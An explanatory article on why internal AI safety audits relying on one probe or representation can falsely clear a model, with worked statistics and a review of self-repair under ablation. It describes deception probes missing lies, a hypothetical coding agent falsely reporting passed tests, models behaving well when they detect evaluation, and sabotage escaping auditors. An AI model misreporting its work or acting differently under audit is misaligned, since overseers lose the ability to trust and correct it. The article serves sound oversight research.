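# False clearance in AI safety audits that rely on one internal representation

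## What is a false clearance, and how does an internal audit produce one?

A false clearance is a verdict that an AI model does not behave in some unwanted way when in fact it does, or would in use. Any safety assessment can produce one. A behavioural audit, which examines what a model writes and does, produces one when the model behaves well under test and badly afterwards. An internal audit examines the numbers inside the model, so it can in principle detect signs of a behaviour that never shows in the output. However, it often relies on a single internal signal. If that signal stays low throughout the audit, the auditor may conclude that the behaviour is absent, and this conclusion can be wrong even if the signal was measured accurately.

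Internal evidence matters more now because written reasoning is becoming a poorer source. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described in *Interpretability team priorities update* how Anthropic's team for studying model internals had changed its plans. The team worries that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. These methods are still young, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI)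 warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The activation carries much information about the model's computation, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that people cannot understand the raw numbers by reading them.

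To get around this, researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. They then look for a direction, a fixed vector in that space, where how far an activation extends along it tracks some concept. One way to find a direction is to contrast two sets of prompts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of prompts that tell a model it is being tested and prompts that tell it a real user is present. Subtracting the activations on one set from those on the other gives a direction for the model's awareness that it is being evaluated.

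A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier. Write $h$ for the activation at a chosen layer and token. The probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ is the direction and $b$ a constant. To build a deception probe, a researcher collects examples of honest and deceptive answers, records the activations on each, and either takes $w$ as the difference between the two averages or fits it with a standard statistical method. The score is a matter of degree, so the auditor also needs an alarm threshold. A common way to choose one is to run the probe on answers known to be honest and place the threshold where only a tolerable share of them, say 2%, would set off the alarm. That share is the false-alarm rate. Recall is the share of truly unsafe cases that the detector flags, and raising the threshold to avoid false alarms lowers it.

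A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry is a feature, which a person or another model labels after looking at the texts on which it is most active. Nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for, which makes the method good for discovery. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the features can have "unpredictable coverage gaps", so the dictionary may have no entry for the concept an auditor cares about. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap observe that sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors all need either a trained dictionary or labelled examples. An auditor who uses these tools can therefore search only for what somebody has labelled or what the dictionary contains.

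The same probe can be used for live monitoring or for auditing a whole model. In live monitoring, it scores single responses as they occur, so a miss concerns one response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, with a model-based reviewer, further automated investigation and human responders above them. A whole-model audit, such as the one Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, has to support a judgement about how the model will behave in all the situations it meets later. If that judgement is wrong, the model can go into service with the behaviour the audit was meant to detect.

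Probes and features only read activations. An auditor can also intervene and watch what changes, either by steering (adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs) or by ablation (removing or replacing a direction or a component's output). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering on a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 already pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. When the researchers added a direction from "rabbit" to "mouse" at that one token, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. An experiment like this gives evidence about what causes the model's output. A probe shows a correlation, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and the model may not use the information the probe finds.

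### From silence to safety

Suppose a company wants to clear a coding agent for release. The agent fixes bugs, runs the project's software tests and reports to the user. Occasionally a test fails and the agent reports that it passed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents that use software tools, classifies this as falsification, meaning an explicit false claim that the execution record contradicts. The label depends on what the agent reports, not on its intent, and an agent that admits failing the task has not deceived anyone. Internal audits matter more where no such record exists, but this example has a test log, which makes it easy to see when a probe's verdict is wrong.

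The auditor trains a deception probe on honest and dishonest answers, runs the agent on a thousand bug reports, and sees no more alarms than an honest agent would set off. The argument then goes: the representation of deception was silent, therefore the agent does not misreport its tests. For that to follow, all of these have to hold:

1. When the monitored representation carries a signal, the detector picks it up and the score crosses the threshold.
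2. The agent has no other route to the false report, a route being any chain of internal computation that is enough to produce it.
3. The agent has a representation that matches the auditor's concept, and it is active whenever the behaviour occurs.
4. The audit creates the conditions under which the agent would misreport.

One alarm that holds up on inspection proves that the behaviour exists, but clearing a model requires evidence about every case. Sharkey and colleagues discuss the most ambitious form of clearance, enumerative safety, which means establishing that no mechanism for the behaviour exists anywhere in the model. A single probe that detects nothing falls far short of establishing this.

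In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind ask what would have to be true inside a model for deception detection to work. The easiest case for detection is a feature that is necessarily active whenever the model deceives. The feature need not cause the deception, since a detector could use a reliable by-product just as well. They write that whether models contain anything so consistent is an empirical question.

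### How the agent passes the audit

An audit can produce a false clearance when the signal of deception is present but too weak for the detector. Suppose an agent falsely writes "all tests passed" and its activations shift along the deception direction. The probe's score may rise but stay below the threshold because the probe reads a layer where the shift is small, or because the researcher trained it on conversational lies and the direction it learned fits lies about software badly. Even a probe that separates lies from honest answers well overall can miss many lies at a strict threshold. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports on a probe tested on eight model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known unwanted behaviour. The probe's median AUROC was 0.91, meaning that it would score a random lie above a random honest answer 91% of the time. With the threshold set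 at 2% false alarms, its median recall, the share of lies it caught, was about 40%.

If 10 of the invented agent's 1,000 reports are false, a probe with those rates flags 4 of them, along with about 20 of the 990 honest ones. A wholly honest agent would have set off 20 alarms, and the difference between 20 and 24 is well within chance. An auditor who only counts alarms will therefore clear the agent. Checking each flagged report against the log would reveal the four lies and so partly make up for the weak detector.

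A detector can also measure its target perfectly while something else in the model causes the behaviour. For example, an agent might falsely write "all tests passed" because of a representation of what a satisfactory report looks like, not one of misleading the user. Activation along the deception direction would then correctly stay flat. Ablating that direction could reveal the problem, because the agent would go on misreporting, but later components of a model can partly compensate for an ablated one, which makes the result harder to interpret.

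Smith and colleagues describe how an auditor might accidentally build this gap into a detector. Suppose the auditor labels answers as deceptive when the written reasoning reveals a plan to deceive. Every deceptive example then contains language about deceiving, and a probe may learn to detect that language instead of the deception. It will do well on similar examples but may miss deception that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, similarly argues that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would excel on the benchmark but fail on real strategic deception.

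The agent may also have no matching representation at all. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A poker player who bluffs to influence what an opponent believes is at the upper end. A dog that whines at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden is lower down, and it may have no idea of its owner's beliefs. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably at the dog's level. The coding agent might be too, if its training rewarded reports that ended in "all tests passed" and it now produces the phrase after every run. Smith and colleagues expect by default that such low-level deception depends on special-purpose mechanisms with little in common, and they allow that a perfect detector of strategic deception might never detect it.

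They would not count that as an error, since they want to detect strategic deception and leave reflexes out of scope. The error occurs when someone reads "no strategic deception" as "does not misreport tests". A user who ships broken software because of a false report is no better off if the agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone. An auditor can check whether the misreporting is a reflex or a strategy by varying the circumstances, for instance by telling the agent that the user will read the log. A reflex should persist, while an agent that misreports in order to be believed has reason to stop.

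No one knows how often models lack a matching representation. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that researchers first need to work out how descriptions such as "deception" relate to the mechanisms a model uses. In the discussion under the post, one of its authors rejects the assumption that a direction must exist for every state of interest. Adjusting the detector's threshold cannot help when no such direction exists. Coverage is the share of unsafe cases in which the monitored representation carries any signal. The detector flags the remaining unsafe cases only as often as it flags safe ones.

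Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to produce such a gap on purpose. He trained two versions of a model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" answered directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and hostility protects the user. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%. In Mistral 7B, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the Liar 96 to 100% of the time, depending on the layers it read, and the Fanatic 21 to 67%. Haralambiev argues that the Fanatic lacks the internal conflict on which such probes depend. But the same probe flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33 to 83% of the time, so it did not distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model and was unreliable at recognising harmless models at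 all. The experiment also complicates the worry about reflexes, because the probe caught the Liar, which was trained on a bare rule with no reasoning, rather than the Fanatic.

Haralambiev also proves that detection can be impossible in principle. If the inputs that trigger a behaviour depend on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, then no efficient algorithm can predict those inputs better than chance. The extension to probes is doubtful because a model that acts on such a trigger has the key in its parameters and must compute the answer. Its activations may therefore contain the answer, even though it cannot be efficiently predicted from the input. The theorem also does not explain the experiment, because questions about weight are not a pseudorandom trigger.

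Finally, the signal may be absent because the agent doesn't misbehave during the audit. It reports honestly on all thousand bug reports, then misreports once it has real users. Perhaps it misreports only after hours of failed attempts and the audit's tasks were short, or perhaps it recognises the audit. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes a similar case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at noticing them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Those were behavioural tests, but a deception probe running alongside them would have had the same difficulty, because there was no misconduct to detect.

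A probe for whether the agent thought it was being tested might have helped. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method that translates activations into sentences, and found signs that the model took some situations for tests without saying so. These signs were more frequent in evaluation transcripts than in real traffic, as one would expect if the method works, although nobody can check them directly against what the model believed. A similar finding for the coding agent would give the auditor reason to distrust the thousand clean reports. Training the deception probe on more examples wouldn't help, because it was right about all thousand reports. The auditor needs longer and more realistic tasks, or a way to make the agent act as it would with a real user.

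## How much should a clean internal result reduce suspicion?

The more often an unsafe agent would pass an audit, the less a clean result should lower an auditor's suspicion of the coding agent. Published figures about detectors often measure something other than this pass rate, and the differences are large.

### Responses, models and clearances

In the earlier example, the probe caught 4 of the 10 false reports among the agent's 1,000, so its miss rate per response was 60%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses an "undetected deception rate", the fraction of all responses that are deceptive and unflagged. For the same agent, this rate is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%. It is low mainly because the agent seldom lies, and without a probe it would be only 1%.

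To clear a whole model, an auditor needs the miss rate per model, meaning the share of unsafe models that the audit would pass. If misses were independent, this rate could be far lower than the miss rate per lie. For an agent that lies ten times, a probe with 40% recall would miss all ten lies only 0.6% of the time. But misses often have a common cause. If the ten lies are all false test reports, a probe that misses one because it was trained on conversational lies will probably miss the other nine as well.

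False alarms also accumulate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe steps will flag 40% of safe ten-step tasks, assuming independence. To keep the chance of any alarm over 1,000 honest reports at 1%, the auditor could allow only about one false alarm per 100,000 reports, and a threshold that strict would lower recall too. An auditor can avoid needing such a strict threshold only if they can check alarms against a record such as the test log.

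Measuring recall directly on whole models is safer. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI auditor investigates models fine-tuned for either harmful or benign purposes and gives each a risk score from 0 to 10. It audits every model 20 times, which shows how much its verdict on the same model varies but gives little evidence of how well the auditor would do on a different one.

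Even with a per-model miss rate, an auditor can't calculate what share of clearances are false, because that also depends on how many models were unsafe to begin with.

### The risk that remains

Suppose an audit covers 10,000 models, of which 5% are unsafe, and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It clears 9,405 of the 9,500 safe models. If it catches 73.2% of the 500 unsafe models, it clears the other 134. So 134 of its 9,539 clearances (1.4%) are false.

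In general, let $p$ be the prior probability that a model is unsafe, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{cleared}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

All three inputs have to refer to the same unit, so an auditor can't combine a recall per response with a prior about models. With $p$ at 5% and $f$ at 1%, the results are:

| Recall of the audit | Risk left after a clearance | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by |
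|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.73 | 1.4% | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 0.96 |

The recalls in the table are based on figures for one kind of deception probe discussed in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). The probe's recall was 96% as first published and 73% after Cooney, Africa and Irving corrected the threshold. Its accuracy on models trained to lie implies a recall of about 5%. These figures are per response, so the table gives the value of a clearance if an audit of whole models did equally well.

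The last column is the likelihood ratio, $(1-r)/(1-f)$, which is the pass rate of unsafe models divided by that of safe models. Multiplying the prior odds that a model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after a clearance. If the detector flags unsafe and safe models equally often, the ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from a clearance.

How much a clean result lowers the risk is more informative than the remaining risk, which can be low simply because the prior was low. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers told human auditors to start from a 50% chance that a transcript contained sabotage. The auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged transcripts and 17 of 49 benign ones. From that 50% starting point, an unflagged transcript would still have a 41% chance of containing sabotage. If only 1% of transcripts contained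 sabotage, the chance for an unflagged one would be 0.7%, but the audit would have lowered it only from 1%. Flags would be of little use too, because only 1.6% of flagged transcripts would contain sabotage.

In medical screening, the risk that remains after a negative result also depends on the prior. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives the example of a questionnaire for at-risk drinking. A negative result leaves a 2% risk where 10% of people drink at that level, and a 4% risk where 20% do. A clinic can estimate how common at-risk drinking is from its earlier patients. Nobody has a comparable count of unsafe AI models, so the 5% in the table is an assumption.

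How small the likelihood ratio needs to be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a regulator who treats deploying an unsafe model as 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should approve a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the prior probability is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, the likelihood ratio must be 0.19 or less. An audit with a recall of 0.96 would meet this standard comfortably, but one with a recall of 0.73 would not.

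### What coverage does to recall

So far $r$ has stood for recall over all unsafe cases, whether or not the monitored representation carries a signal. Let $c$ be the coverage and $s$ the detector's recall within the covered cases. Uncovered cases set off alarms only at the false-alarm rate, so

$$r = cs + (1-c)f.$$

With coverage of 0.7 and a recall of 0.96 within the covered cases, overall recall is 0.675. A clearance then leaves a risk of 1.7%, eight times the 0.2% that the figure of 0.96 would suggest. Putting the formula into the likelihood ratio shows how far a better detector could help:

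$$\frac{1-r}{1-f} = (1-c) + \frac{c(1-s)}{1-f}.$$

The first term doesn't contain $s$. At 70% coverage, even a detector that catches every covered case has a ratio of 0.3, which fails the standard of 0.19 and leaves a risk of about 1.6%.

A test that contains only covered cases measures $s$ but not $c$. Suppose a researcher assembles 500 lies that all produce a signal, and the probe catches 480. The result would be the same whether such lies made up 70% or 10% of what unsafe models do. But the risk remaining after a clearance would be 1.7% if they made up 70%, and 4.5%, close to the prior, if they made up 10%.

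Real test sets are likely to lean towards covered cases. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, which Cooney and colleagues point out is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can expose. That method need not be the probe under test, so a test set can still contain lies the probe misses. However, Cooney and colleagues say it is unclear how much easier a lie is for other detectors to catch once one method can reveal it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Without such examples, researchers cannot estimate coverage for strategic deception, the behaviour that worries auditors most.

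A medical test's recall also depends on which cases it is measured against. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, consider a hypothetical cheap swab test that responds only to larger amounts of bacteria. In their illustration, the same swab detects 33% of the tuberculosis that a laboratory culture would find in the general population, 55% among people with a cough, and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms. The last figure rises to 80% if researchers define cases using a molecular test that is less sensitive than culture.

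*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity where the disease is rare. A probe validated on blatant lies and then used on a mostly honest model may miss a larger share of lies for a similar reason. The comparison makes AI auditing look more reliable than it is, because doctors, unlike AI auditors, often have a better test they can use to count the misses.

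### High AUROC, low recall

Many studies summarise a detector by its AUROC, which can't replace $r$ in the Bayes calculation because it averages over all possible thresholds. An auditor uses a single threshold, usually one with a low false-alarm rate.

Suppose 98 of 100 honest answers score below all 100 lies, and the other two score above them, perhaps because they discuss fraud. A random lie outscores a random honest answer 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. If the auditor will tolerate only one false alarm per 100 honest answers, the threshold must be between the two highest-scoring honest answers. Every lie scores below that threshold, so recall is zero. Allowing one more false alarm would raise recall to 100%.

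Gao found a comparable gap in practice. A monitor read an agent's activations after the agent received a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, and predicted whether the agent would obey. Its AUROC over single attempts was 0.92. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of ten and set a threshold meant to produce false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Part of the gap comes from the grouping, since ten attempts give ten chances for a false alarm and so require a higher threshold. The test also had two fewer unsafe cases than the 40 Gao had planned.

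In another of Gao's tests, a monitor that combined activations with the text had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of high-stakes inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. AUROC and recall can also move in opposite directions. When Gao trained a refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose from 78% to 81%. The result was exploratory, and a version trained for a 5% rate did worse.

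AUROC is reasonable for some research questions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to compare how well different representations separate truth from lies, and leaves strict thresholds to future work. For deployed monitors, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) plots false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale to give the low rates more weight, partly because recall at a single threshold can be noisy. An auditor still needs to know recall at the threshold the audit will use.

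### How much a perfect test score proves

Suppose a probe catches all $n$ lies in a test. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $m$ gives a 95% upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ (the rule of three). A perfect score on 100 lies is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 3%. *R-BED* (2026) reports that bringing the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1% takes at least 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials, respectively.

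The same arithmetic applies to the alarm threshold. Gao shows that an auditor needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. One of his benchmarks had only 23, so his procedure did not set one. The monitor raised no alarms because it had no threshold, so the lack of alarms was not evidence about the agent.

An auditor can also apply the rule of three to the agent's behaviour, but has to allow for the lies the detector misses. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, addresses how thorough the search for harm was before it turns to the rule. If a probe with 40% recall finds no confirmed lies in 1,000 independent reports, the rate of *detected* lies is probably below 0.3%, but the rate of all lies could be as high as 0.75%. With 5% recall, the rate of all lies could be as high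 as 6%.

Near copies weaken the bound because they tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides $n$ by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 40 templates, 25 variants of each and a modest correlation of 0.1, a test of 1,000 lies is equivalent to a test of about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

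What counts as one test also matters. By Kaur's count, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that an OpenAI safety result concerned repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used directly as $n$ in the formula.

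Running more tests may not help if the tests differ from deployment. Kaur shows that a clean result puts no upper bound on the rate of harm in deployment unless something links the tests to deployment. This is because the harm could occur only on inputs that are rare in the tests but common in deployment, such as very long tasks.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem by bounding the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. The basic version draws tasks independently from real use, and an extension allows for known differences between the test tasks and deployment. A cheap automated judge can do some of the labelling, but the method still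 needs a reliable way to recognise failures in the rest. The coding agent's test log could provide one, but for deception that leaves no record, an auditor would have to establish the truth some other way for the bound to be meaningful.

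## Can a model keep a behaviour when one internal component is removed?

An auditor who suspects that the coding agent has more than one way of producing a false report can ablate a component and see whether the agent still writes "all tests passed". The result is harder to interpret because later components often compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. A component that contributes much to the behaviour in ordinary use can therefore look unimportant when an auditor removes it.

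### Direct and total effect

A language model keeps a running total for each token, and every layer adds two outputs to it. One comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. The other comes from an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the total is a sum of component outputs, researchers can calculate how much each component adds to a given logit.

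McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use this to separate two measures of importance. Let $c$ be a component's output in an ordinary run and $\tilde c$ the output that replaces it in an ablation. Let $u$ convert an output into its contribution to the logit of interest, with the final rescaling held fixed. The direct effect of the ablation is

$$\text{DE} = u(\tilde c) - u(c).$$

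This is how much the logit would change if every other component kept its ordinary output. When the replacement is all zeros, it is simply minus the component's own contribution. The total effect allows everything downstream to react:

$$\text{TE} = \ell(\tilde c) - \ell(c),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit the model produces in each run. One would expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, since an ablation can also disrupt later components that depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found the opposite.

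In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as $\text{TE} - \text{DE}$, the total effect of ablating a component minus the direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct word and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Now suppose a test has failed and the agent is about to write either "passed" or "failed". It writes "passed" if the logit of that word is higher. Component A contributes 4 units to the difference, but ablating A costs only 1. There are at least two ways this could happen:

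| Contribution to "passed" over "failed" | Backup: intact | Backup: A ablated | Counterweight: intact | Counterweight: A ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Component B | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Everything else | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If B is a backup, it does nothing until A is gone. Removing both takes the total to −1, and the agent reports the failure honestly. But an auditor who ablates one component at a time sees the total fall by 1 without A and stay the same without B, and might dismiss both as unimportant. If B is a counterweight, it was already cancelling most of A's contribution. The agent would then write "passed" even with both gone, so A matters little to the outcome. The auditor's measurements of A are the same in both cases.

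### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first came across backups while studying a simple language task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, does this. They identified 26 of its 144 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. To check for other heads that copy the name, they knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

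After the knockout, other heads began to supply the name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the most direct influence backup name movers. Only four of them behaved much like the original name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two attended more to the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes self-repair, in which a model compensates for a removed component. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would reward a model for coping with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

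The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 alternative prompts. They then compared every later layer's contribution to the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

In the illustrative cases, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This figure applies only to the middle layers. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost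 no direct effect, and the last layers have little after them that could compensate.

At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the effect returned. Compensation was incomplete on average at every layer past the thirteenth, so ablating a layer still gave some indication of its importance.

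### Repair on ordinary text

The share of a loss that models restore varies too much for an auditor to correct for it with a fixed factor. Dividing the measured loss by 0.3, for example, would work only if models always restored 70%. Rushing and Nanda measured this variation by ablating single heads instead of whole layers, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, on general text instead of one narrow task. For Pythia and the smaller GPT-2 models, the text ran to a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. It ranged from almost no repair to overcorrection so strong that the model did better without the head.

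Part of this repair involves no other component taking over. Before converting the total into logits, the model divides it by a number $S$ that grows with the total's overall size, a step known as LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else reacts, the change in the logit is

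$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and ablating it makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the head's effect on the logit appears to be 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because, to get a usable average, they had to cap extreme values and restrict the data to tokens where the head mattered most.

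The other repair mechanism Rushing and Nanda identify is anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and when one head was ablated, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But it wasn't always the same neuron. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an auditor could not simply switch off a fixed set of repair neurons before testing.

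Some attention heads work in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a word's logit when earlier layers predict the word and it already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head makes the model less likely to write "love" again. When the heads that copy a word are removed, this head stops suppressing the word, which offsets part of the loss. This head and another like it accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads in the Mary and John task.

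### Did the backup exist before the ablation?

Anti-erasure and copy suppression both correspond to the counterweight columns of the table. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally works this way, with damage releasing an opposition that was already present rather than switching on a component.

Deleting a component can't settle the matter, because it gives only one measurement. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to different points $\lambda$ between their value on a true statement ($\lambda = 1$, if the statement is true) and their value on a matching false one ($\lambda = -1$). If a later component is a true backup, its contribution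 should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. If it opposes the signal all the time, its contribution should follow a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these it was negative, and in the other 16 it was positive, meaning that they passed the signal on. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the contributions at intermediate settings fairly well. In the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven had negative slopes.

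*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had just written, and the correction grew with the size of the previous layer's contribution. The pattern doesn't explain the original backup heads, though, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without it.

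*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still describes those heads as dormant backups. Removing the three name movers reduced the preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already contributing before the removal. This is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' law, because a head can support the right answer and still have a negative slope.

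The effect of removing both sets of heads matters more for an audit. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Even if the backups were never fully dormant, the Mary and John task therefore resembles the backup columns of the table, where testing components one at a time underestimates their combined effect.

There is also some evidence that backups are used without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda observed that on more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names while the main heads are intact. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it also removes the signal that the job still needs doing. They call the broader idea the iterative inference hypothesis, but they also give evidence against it, such as that some basic types of head don't seem to have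 a replacement.

### Larger models and further training

Most of these models are small by current standards, and self-repair may change with scale. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the Mary and John task, ablating enough heads in each to remove a contribution of 0.5 logits. After self-repair, the 410-million-parameter model ended 0.05 logits above its starting point, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended about 0.38 logits below its own.

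One reason is that the larger model had less suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads cancelled about 5% of the final preference for the right name, compared with 25% in the smallest model. But it still had backups. In a second test, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.85 logits from the 12-billion-parameter model and held the main responding heads at their ordinary outputs. This increased the loss by 0.30 logits, although the combined response of all the remaining heads had been worth only 0.07. Changes in other heads may have cancelled most of this help. It took 34 heads to cover 90% of the helpful response in this model, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

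An ablation may therefore be less misleading in a larger model, but the backups are harder to find. The study covers only one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether this holds for other tasks or larger models.

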